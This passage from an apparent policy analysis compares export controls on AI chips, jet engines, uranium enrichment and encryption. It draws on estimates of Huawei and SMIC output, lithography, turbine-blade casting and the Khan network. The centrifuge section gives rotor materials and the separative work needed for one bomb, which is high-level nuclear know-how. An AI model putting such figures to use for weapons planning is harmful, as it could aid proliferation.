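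Philip Hanson's explanation is that Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new technology could interrupt output and brought little reward if it worked. In the chemical industry, he found that imported plants led to further dependence on imports. Managers at one plant made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and the number of turns.

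The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* lists quarrels within and between ministries, slow maintenance, and officials' fear that opponents of the government would use computers. It also says computer makers got little feedback from their customers. This must have made it harder to improve a copied design, since the makers often wouldn't have known what was wrong with it. The agency thought similar problems explained the lag in microelectronics.

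In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense predicted that the gap would widen again because copying chips would get harder. Engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and master more complicated manufacturing steps. The 8080 had only a few thousand transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. A current AI chip has tens of billions or more, so copying one connection by connection is no longer a practical way to catch up.

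### How much of the lag the embargo caused

In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) argue that the Soviet Union mostly caused its own technological lag. Washington loosened its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, yet the gap never closed. They add that even studies designed to measure how the controls affected Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of an effect. If Soviet industry couldn't make good use of Western technology, withholding it would have made little difference.

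The Pentagon's figures only partly fit this argument. If they are roughly right, the gap narrowed by about six years in the decade when the Soviet Union was filling its factories with Western equipment. The equipment therefore seems to have helped it catch up with existing products, even if it didn't help Soviet engineers invent new ones. A stricter embargo on chipmaking equipment might have kept the gap closer to ten years.

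But the Pentagon's estimates of the lead are hard to reconcile. Maurice Mountain's 1978 estimate of two to five years is far below the 10–12 years the Pentagon later gave for the mid-1970s, though the two estimates may have compared different products. The Soviet collectors' records are also ambiguous. The collectors met only about a third of their requests each year, which the Pentagon took as a sign that Western controls and security were working, but some requests may have failed for other reasons.

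This evidence is too weak to quantify how much of the lag the embargo caused, but it suggests that the embargo caused more of it when governments enforced the controls well.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

In work published in April 2023, Levin and colleagues expected China to have some of the same trouble, because the state played a large part in research and universities had weak links with companies. Later that year Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. ("7-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) *Hard Then, Harder Now* also points to solar cells and lithium-ion batteries, where Chinese companies absorbed foreign technology and came to dominate world markets.

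SMIC made its advanced chips with imported machines that weren't designed to print such small features in one step. It had plainly learned to use the equipment well, but it still had to produce enough chips. Epoch AI estimates the following for 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average per chip, in H100-equivalents | 0.59 | 3.9 |

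Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about 15% of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips is under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share reaches 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and still put the share at 4%. These figures leave out other suppliers, such as Cambricon in China and Google and AMD in the United States.

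The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip in 2026, can perform 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, compared with 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300. On 8-bit numbers, it is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The gap is smaller after adjusting for price. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for the better version of the 950 and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much processing per dollar but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more for running a finished model.

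Huawei also compensates by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72. IEEE ComSoc reports that Huawei's Eric Xu acknowledged that a single Ascend can't match an Nvidia chip, but called the company's linked systems the most powerful in the world. These systems use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software makes the real gap wider than the gap in specifications.

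### Yield and production time

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and yield is the share of dies that work. A single defect can ruin a die, so larger dies have lower yields. If defects fall at random, the expected yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Huawei's 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. If there were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen for illustration, about 26% of those dies would work. The Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and about 45% of those would work at the same defect rate.

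Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to get more usable ones, since it was relying more on SMIC and less on TSMC. Smaller dies leave less silicon in each chip for computing. SMIC's best process also fits only 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does with comparable technology. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC. Engineers often learn whether a change has worked only by testing the finished chips. In two years TSMC could complete eight rounds of production and testing and SMIC only three, so SMIC's engineers may also learn more slowly.

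### The shortage of memory

Most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues identified HBM as the bottleneck for Huawei. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how severe the shortage has become:

| Chip | Number | Probable source of memory |
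|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, another Chinese company |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. About a third use foreign HBM, and half use none. Even the 16% figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in November, and that Huawei hadn't named the supplier of the memory it sells as its own.

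Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the 2028 advantages (11 × 9) implies that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would produce about 1% of Nvidia's computing power that year, despite having far more memory than now. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories made, it would reach about 11%.

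### Why extreme ultraviolet lithography is hard to reproduce

A lithography machine prints circuits by shining light through or off a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use 193-nanometre light, and the best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light.

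Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the process has to take place in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors. The machine therefore needs a very powerful source, and ASML makes the light by hitting tiny droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. The mirrors must be almost perfectly smooth, and the machine has to run all day for years while positioning each wafer to within a few nanometres.

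Stealing the drawings for an EUV lithography machine wouldn't be enough to build one, because much of the difficulty is in making the parts and keeping them working together. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't start using EUV in mass production until about 2019, even though ASML could buy from the best suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Chinese engineers may need less time because they know that the method works and some of them used to work for ASML.

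In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. It produces 15 watts, while the sources in ASML's production machines produce 250 watts or more. If a machine could expose 150 wafers an hour with a 250-watt source, it would expose about nine with a 15-watt source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the source three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) is similarly cautious. China also has a complete EUV prototype, but it had produced no chips by August, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

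Chinese companies have made more progress with immersion DUV machines. These can print 28-nanometre chips in a single exposure and reach 7 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China wouldn't make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. A month later, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relayed a report that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass production and would deliver its first machines to SMIC and two other chipmakers that year. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day.

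The news doesn't necessarily refute the forecast. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the programme as moving towards limited commercial use. James puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. But even a few working machines could reveal problems that a prototype wouldn't, which engineers could correct in later models.

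### Do the controls speed up substitution?

Critics argue that export controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Before October 2022, a Chinese AI company could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker hardware and software. With Nvidia restricted, the company has to buy Chinese chips, report their faults and adapt its own programs to them. Huawei then earns money for research and can invest in new factories with more confidence of finding customers.

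The evidence that Chinese demand has shifted toward domestic chips is fairly strong. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market has "dropped to zero". Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and Beijing's push for self-reliance.

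That push began before the 2022 controls. China set up its main state investment fund for chips, known as the Big Fund, in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. So the controls can't explain why China wanted its own AI chips, but they can more plausibly explain why Chinese companies started buying them in such numbers, since subsidizing a factory doesn't make customers prefer its products.

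Beijing could have created some of this demand itself by discouraging companies from buying American chips. After Washington opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, shipments stalled while the Chinese government promoted local hardware. The American controls probably made this policy easier to justify to Chinese companies, which had seen how suddenly Washington could cut off their supply.

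Extra demand also can't produce more chips straight away if Huawei is already short of memory. In 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output would match the computing power of everything Huawei makes. With free trade, Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought more than that. The controls have therefore probably reduced China's total supply of computing power so far, even if they have increased Huawei's sales. The critics would be right about the total only if the extra revenue increased later production by more than China has lost in the meantime. On Epoch AI's projections, that is unlikely before 2030.

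### What developers say about scarcity

Chinese AI developers have described the chip shortage as a serious problem. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's difficulty was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its late 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading American models because it was trained with less computing power. Moonshot also expected its releases to slow down without overseas data centres. A company that is behind has some reason to blame its hardware, but DeepSeek's admission about its own model is harder to dismiss.

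Larger companies seem to be short of chips too. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites Bloomberg's analysts as saying that doubling Ascend production could ease a chip bottleneck at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that scarcity may have made Chinese developers more inventive. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many observers concluded that the controls had failed, because R1 rivalled American models despite using fewer and weaker chips. Scarcity probably encouraged efficient programming, but developers with plenty of chips also benefit from more efficient methods, so having fewer chips is still a disadvantage.

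DeepSeek's hardware makes the case even weaker evidence about the controls. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reports that the company trained R1 on Nvidia H800s, which exporters could sell to China without a licence until October 2023. It had reportedly trained a model released in May 2024 on A100s that it stockpiled before the 2022 rule. R1 therefore provides a lot of evidence about DeepSeek's engineers and the gap in the first rule, but little about what a Chinese developer could do under a rule without that gap.

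### Stockpiles and late controls on equipment

Buyers who expect a control can stock up before it takes effect, and what they buy determines how long the stock will help them. Suppose a rival has time for one last purchase and can spend the same money on 100,000 finished chips, the foreign parts for 150,000 chips, or machines that can make 50,000 chips a year. The finished chips will work until they wear out or become obsolete. The parts will run out after the factory has made 150,000 chips. The machines can make 250,000 chips in five years if the rival can maintain them and get the materials.

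Chinese companies have stocked up on all three. They ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia's A800s and other permitted chips for 2023 and 2024. The Decoder reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei got around the controls to stockpile over 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies each. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's total shipments for 2024 and 2025 at about 1.3 million AI chips, so its output in those years depended largely on the dies it had obtained from Taiwan.

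The United States didn't restrict HBM until December 2024, 26 months after its first rule on AI chips. Until then, Chinese companies could legally buy it in huge quantities, and Huawei could combine Korean memory with Taiwanese dies in chips that counted as Chinese. An earlier control on memory would probably have prevented a good part of Huawei's 2025 production.

Controls on equipment came late as well. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines in bulk before allied governments acted, and Washington added 24 more types of equipment to its list only in December 2024. By then China had lost legal access to the best AI chips, which gave it a strong reason to make its own, but its chipmakers could still buy many of the machines they needed. If governments had restricted the equipment first, Chinese companies would have had less warning and fewer machines when the chip controls began.

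Stockpiling also makes it easy to misjudge a control in its early years. Lind and Mastanduno expect controls to work best at the start, but a control can look weaker than it is while a stockpile lasts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign dies and HBM in 2026, so Huawei's output in 2027 should be a much better guide to what Chinese factories can do without them.

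## Controls that lasted longer: jet engines and uranium enrichment

China has tried since the 1970s to build fighter engines as good as Western ones, and in 2026 it was only beginning to field one that comes close. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could probably build them. Export controls may deserve less credit for these two cases than their supporters often give them, because China also struggled for decades to make an engine that Britain had willingly licensed to it, and most countries without nuclear weapons have never tried to get them.

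### Why turbine blades are hard to copy

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The combustion chamber and the turbine make up most of the hot section. 19FortyFive reports that the turbine blades in China's newest fighter engine have to withstand more than 1,600 °C, but the nickel alloys in such blades melt at roughly 1,300 to 1,400 °C. A thin ceramic coating and air flowing through narrow channels inside each blade keep the metal below its melting point.

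Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, called grains. Under heat and load it slowly stretches, and cracks form where the grains meet. A single-crystal blade has no boundaries between grains. To make one, a foundry pours molten alloy into a ceramic mould and draws the mould slowly out of the furnace, so that the metal solidifies from one end to the other as a single crystal.

A small disturbance or a trace of dissolved gas can start extra grains and ruin the blade. The newsletter writer aakash, in *Why Jet Engines Aren’t “Made In China”*, says that established makers get good blades from only 50–70% of their castings, and that a newcomer's yield would stay in the low tens of percent for years. To get 100 good blades, a foundry has to cast about 167 at a 60% yield and about 667 at a 15% yield.

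A rival can buy a finished turbine blade and measure its shape and alloy, but its engineers still won't know how fast to draw out the mould or which of dozens of settings to change when a batch fails. People learn this from years of failed batches and write little of it down. Coating the blades also takes experience, since a slight mistake in preparing the surface may show up only when the coating flakes off in service. According to aakash, only seven companies worldwide can make turbine blades at scale.

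Export rules therefore concentrate on know-how. The US State Department licenses the most advanced military engines and their design data as weapons. The Commerce Department controls hot-section technology for other engines, including civilian ones. Following the Wassenaar Arrangement, its list covers the technology for single-crystal blades that last more than 400 hours at 1,000 °C under a stress of 200 megapascals. Chinese airlines can buy complete Western engines that contain these blades, but an American company would need a licence to teach a Chinese engineer to cast them.

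### China's engines, with and without foreign help

In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey engine for attack aircraft. *Powering Proliferation* (Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues) reports that China was expected to start production in about ten years but took about 30.

After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Western governments restricted arms sales to China, and China turned to Russia. Russia sold China engines, licensed it to build Su-27 fighters and sent engineers to advise in its factories. China's J-10 and J-20 fighters both first flew with Russian engines (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Western embargo didn't keep modern fighters out of China's air force, but it left China dependent on Russia for their engines.

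| Engine | Foreign help | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WS-9 | British licence and machinery | 1976 | Production after about 30 years |
| WS-10 | Russian engines to copy | 1986 | Certified in 2005 |
| WS-15 | No licence | Late 1990s | Flying in what looks like a production J-20A in January 2026 |

The WS-10 was still unreliable after it was certified. Air Power Asia's *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race* (2026) calls the early attempts to copy Russia's AL-31F disastrous and reports that some engines failed after a few dozen flight hours. It describes learning to mass-produce single-crystal blades as the biggest breakthrough.

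The WS-15 is the engine China designed for the J-20. Its state-owned maker announced serial production in March 2023, according to Defense Magazine's *Chinese J-20 Stealth Fighter Completes Key WS-15 Engine Flight*, and a J-20 first flew with two of them that June. Pictures from January 2026 show a jet in yellow primer, which Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* associates with production or acceptance flights. Chinese state television puts the engine's thrust at up to 18.5 tonnes, close to that of the American F-35's engine. The F-22, the American fighter the J-20 most resembles, entered service in 2005, so by this measure China seems about twenty years behind.

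The gap in durability may be larger. Before the WS-15 reached this stage, Holderness and colleagues wrote that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones. At that ratio, a twin-engine fighter would need at least eight Chinese engines to fly as many hours as it could on two Western ones. Nobody outside China knows yet how long the WS-15 lasts.

### How much of the engine delay the controls caused

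The Spey is the best evidence that most of the delay would have happened anyway. China had permission, machinery and the maker's help, and still took three times as long as expected. The comparison is limited because Chinese industry was much poorer in 1976 than in 2000. The Spey was also a 1960s design without single-crystal blades, so it can't show how quickly Chinese engineers would have learned to cast them with Western instruction.

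China also obtained a good deal of technology despite the controls. It bought five-axis machine tools from Germany, Japan and Italy. An American court convicted an engineer, Xiaoqing Zheng, in a case about stolen turbine-sealing secrets, and a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, recruited experts from Western aerospace companies to share what they knew. Holderness and colleagues found that China had not managed to turn such information into competitive engines. Gilli and Gilli argue more generally in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Imperial Germany could match Britain's newest battleships fairly quickly, but no country can match a modern fighter that quickly.

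James Lewis is sceptical of most export controls, but he counts those on designs for military engine components among the few successes. Writing for CEPA, he attributes this to a focus on the know-how needed to build the components. The controls probably did most by preventing engine makers from trading their technology for a share of China's airliner market, as they might otherwise have done. Siemens and Kawasaki made a similar trade in the 2000s, when they gave Chinese partners high-speed train technology in return for orders, and the partners were soon building their own trains. Even without a law, though, engine makers had good reason to guard their casting methods, because anyone who learned them could become a competitor.

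The controls plausibly added some years to a delay that would have lasted decades without them. They were easy to sustain because the companies that had to obey them also wanted to keep the technology secret.

### What a centrifuge needs

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium compound in a thin-walled tube, the rotor, so that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 move towards the wall. Each machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands of them.

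Faster rotors separate better, until they burst. A rotor's wall can reach a speed of at most √(σ/ρ), where σ is the tensile strength of the material and ρ is its density:

| Material | Strength (gigapascals) | Density (kg per cubic metre) | Maximum wall speed (metres a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary structural steel | 0.45 | 7,850 | about 240 |
| Strong aluminium alloy | 0.46 | 2,800 | about 405 |
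| Maraging steel | 1.95 | 8,000 | about 495 |

Maraging steel is exceptionally strong and is also used in aircraft parts and fencing blades. American nuclear export rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, cover it as a rotor material if its strength is 1.95 gigapascals or more. Carbon fibre is lighter and allows even higher speeds. The motor also needs a frequency converter, because a rotor 10 centimetres across with a wall speed of 400 metres a second turns about 1,270 times a second, while mains electricity alternates only 50 or 60 times.

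Enrichment companies measure output in separative work units. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* says that early aluminium and steel centrifuges produced one unit a year or less, and that carbon-fibre machines were approaching 100 by 2004. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, so a country could do it in a year with about 50 of the best machines or 5,000 of the early ones. A country that wants a few bombs can therefore manage with 1960s technology, but an air force with 1960s engines would be badly outclassed.

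### The Khan network

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting of nuclear material overseen by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material or specially designed equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply.

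In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made using a Canadian reactor that had no safeguards. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group published a "trigger list" of specially designed items that members would export only under safeguards.

Pakistan got around the list by buying parts with ordinary uses. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a Dutch supplier of Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, recounts that Khan passed Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1974, returned home in 1975 to run its centrifuge programme, and equipped it through his contacts among Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

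Britain learned as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy frequency converters. Factories use similar devices to run many kinds of motor, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list didn't cover them. In October 1978 a British trade official, worried about the effect on other exports, accepted only reluctantly that a licence requirement was the one practicable way to stop a shipment. Britain then had to ask other possible suppliers one by one for similar controls. The group had stopped meeting after September 1977, mainly because France wouldn't make sales conditional on safeguards over all of a buyer's nuclear activities, and the group didn't meet again until 1991.

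Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq, which had signed the treaty, also bought uncontrolled goods and used them to make items on the trigger list. The discovery of its secret programme after the 1991 Gulf War finally moved the suppliers to repair the system. In 1992 they agreed to:

- control a separate list of dual-use goods
- tell each other about refused sales of those goods, and consult the refusing government before approving a similar sale
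- supply trigger-list items to countries without nuclear weapons only if safeguards covered all their nuclear activities

In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a "catch-all" control for unlisted goods that a buyer may want for a weapons programme. Members still decide their own licences, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but if one government has refused a sale, another must consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

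### Did the nuclear controls cause delay?

Nuclear weapons programmes have become slower and less successful. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) counts seven countries that launched dedicated programmes before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one later, only three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average.

The controls don't explain the slowdown well, because they became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after it began. Hymans mostly blames bad management in authoritarian states. In 1987 the head of Iraq's programme asked how long the first centrifuge would take. The lead engineer privately thought it would take two years but said one, and was given 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test. Libya bought everything Khan had to sell, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

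The nuclear engineer Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is more pessimistic about the controls. He studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. By his count, 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources (Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014).

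Management, too, can only be part of the explanation. Hymans accepts that the treaty system closed the simplest routes to a bomb. A country that could once have bought a complete plant had to find thousands of parts, often in secret, and then make them work together. Badly run programmes do this kind of work worst. Kemp similarly concedes in MIT News' *3 Questions* that technological barriers can make a state's internal weaknesses worse. Controls may therefore have delayed Libya by many years but would have delayed a well-organised country by very few.

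The controls also produced information, because a buyer who has to hide a purchase can give away a programme that would otherwise have stayed secret. Britain worked out from Pakistan's attempts to buy frequency converters that Pakistan was building centrifuges. Iraq's purchases on the black market were so blatant that by the late 1980s even inattentive governments had noticed.

Not every delayed program failed. In 2012 Hymans doubted that Iran would build a bomb soon, noting that it had taken 25 years just to start accumulating uranium enriched to 20%. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade, though it had no known bomb. The controls seem to have made enrichment harder, but the average time programs took doesn't show how much of the delay came from controls and how much from bad management.

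### What the treaty and inspections added

A country that buys nuclear equipment under the treaty has already promised not to make weapons and agreed to let inspectors in. According to *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025), 182 states had agreements covering all their peaceful nuclear material by the end of 2024. Of those, 142 also had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA drew up the protocol in 1997 because its inspectors had missed the secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea. American officials checking supercomputers in China had no such rights and needed Beijing's permission for each visit.

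The treaty also made export rules easier for other countries to accept. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members, but by 2015, according to its chair, 79 countries had adopted nuclear control lists. Some developing countries still call the group a cartel that denies them technology the treaty entitles them to. China, itself a member, has taken up their complaint at the United Nations. The group replies that its members have refused few buyers from treaty countries, but it publishes no licensing figures that could confirm this.

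Refusing to sell enrichment plants costs suppliers little, because electricity companies can buy enriched fuel and have no use for centrifuges. The controls were least effective for frequency converters and other parts with many ordinary customers, which British officials hesitated to restrict for fear of losing trade.

The treaty couldn't have achieved this if many governments had been determined to build bombs. Kemp points out that countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but didn't build weapons. He thinks most states value their economic and political ties more than a bomb, particularly if nobody is threatening them.

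### How AI chips compare

| | Jet engines | Uranium enrichment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to make without experience | Yes | No longer, for basic centrifuges | Yes |
| Hard to use once bought | No | Yes, for badly run programmes | No |
| Makers want to withhold what the rules cover | Yes, the know-how | Not the makers of ordinary parts | Not the chip designers |
| Civilian buyers | Many for engines, few for know-how | Few for centrifuges, many for parts | Many |
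| Performance a rival needs | Keeps rising | Fixed since the 1960s | Keeps rising at the frontier |
| Treaty and inspections | No | Yes | No |

Governments created only two of these features, the treaty and the inspections. The others would have existed without export controls, and they account for much of the record that supporters of controls cite.

AI chips are most like jet engines in how hard they are to make. A chip factory, like a blade foundry, depends on engineers who have seen thousands of failures, and low yields still hold back China's output. The controls most like the engine rules are therefore those on chipmaking know-how and equipment, including lithography machines. If chips follow the same pattern, these controls could help keep Chinese factories behind for many years. But China eventually learned to make single-crystal blades, and its chipmakers have far more money and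 civilian customers than its engine makers had in 1986.

By contrast, a finished chip such as a smuggled H200 works as soon as somebody installs it, and programmers all over the world know how to use one. Similarly, China got finished engines from Russia and flew modern fighters with them for years. It has no comparable foreign supplier of advanced AI chips, which is an advantage for the chip controls. On the other hand, engine makers never wanted to sell their casting methods, while Nvidia wants to sell its chips and has lobbied for permission.

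AI chips are also harder to control because they have many civilian buyers. Enrichment plants have few customers, so governments can examine each sale closely. AI chips go to cloud companies, banks, hospitals and universities in most countries, so their market is more like that of frequency converters than centrifuges.

Export controls on chips, like those on jet engines, are better able to keep a rival behind because the best technology keeps improving. Old centrifuges can still enrich uranium for a bomb, and general industrial progress makes them easier to build, so controls on them steadily weaken. A dangerous use of AI that needs only a fixed level of ability is more like the bomb, because controls against it would also weaken as technology improves.

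A treaty on AI chips would be hard to model on the nuclear one. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies in 1975, yet both helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The chip controls are an American attempt to hold back China, which has no reason to accept inspections that would help keep it behind. China might have reason to join rules against something both governments fear, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, but those rules would have a different purpose from the present controls.

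## Cryptography: a control on something that can be copied

China took about 30 years to produce the Spey engine, even with a licence and machinery from Rolls-Royce. Encryption software is far easier to pass on, because anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. The United States still treated encryption as a weapon for decades, and until 2000 its export restrictions kept the strongest kinds out of most ordinary software that American companies sold abroad.

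### How key length works

Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure, called an algorithm, and a secret number, called a key. If the algorithm is well designed, an eavesdropper has no better method than trying every possible key. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so every added bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so finding it takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work.

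In 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, according to Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. At that speed a 56-bit key would have taken about 5,500 years. But a machine built for the purpose could work much faster. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, won a code-breaking contest with a machine that it had built in less than a year for under $250,000. The machine tried 88 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. At the same speed, trying every key would take:

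| Key length (bits) | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, a search finds the key after trying half the possibilities. In January 1999 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999) and a worldwide team of helpers searched 240 billion keys a second and found another 56-bit key in under 23 hours.

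Unlike a faster supercomputer, a longer encryption key costs the user almost nothing extra. Diffie and Landau (2000) note in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that very strong systems seemed no more expensive to build or run than weaker ones. Customers therefore had no reason to settle for a weak product, and by 1998 many wanted 128-bit keys.

### Why governments treated encryption as a weapon

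Until the 1970s, nearly all the buyers of good encryption were armed forces, diplomats and intelligence services. The United States put encryption on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of weapons and other military goods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on export licences and had an interest in keeping those communications readable.

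Even weak encryption can frustrate an intelligence agency if enough people use it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but when many do, the agency has to store or break far more messages than it can handle.

Suppose an agency has one machine as fast as the foundation's, and every message has its own key. The agency can break a 40-bit message in about 6 seconds on average, or roughly 14,000 a day. Breaking a 56-bit message takes nearly five days. If messages use 40-bit encryption, the agency can still read a particular diplomat's mail, but it can't search millions of messages for a suspicious phrase.

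The munitions rules were stricter than those for dual-use goods. An exporter had to name the final customer, which a company selling through dealers often couldn't do, and approval could take months. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the munitions law also didn't require officials to consider whether foreign companies already sold similar products.

Meanwhile, researchers outside government were learning to make good encryption. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), based on a design from IBM, to protect its own unclassified data. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, but the company cut it to 56 bits after discussions with the NSA. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES.

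In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) recounts how an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineers' association that a talk by Stanford researchers on related work might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk. From 1980 cryptographers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency asked for few changes. The government had in effect lost control of the knowledge but could still control products.

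Computers then began to exchange payments, contracts and medical records over open networks, so banks and shops needed encryption too. Officials couldn't separate these users from armies by limiting the strength of the encryption. Diffie and Landau point out that a system good enough for a billion-dollar transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

### The 40-bit limit

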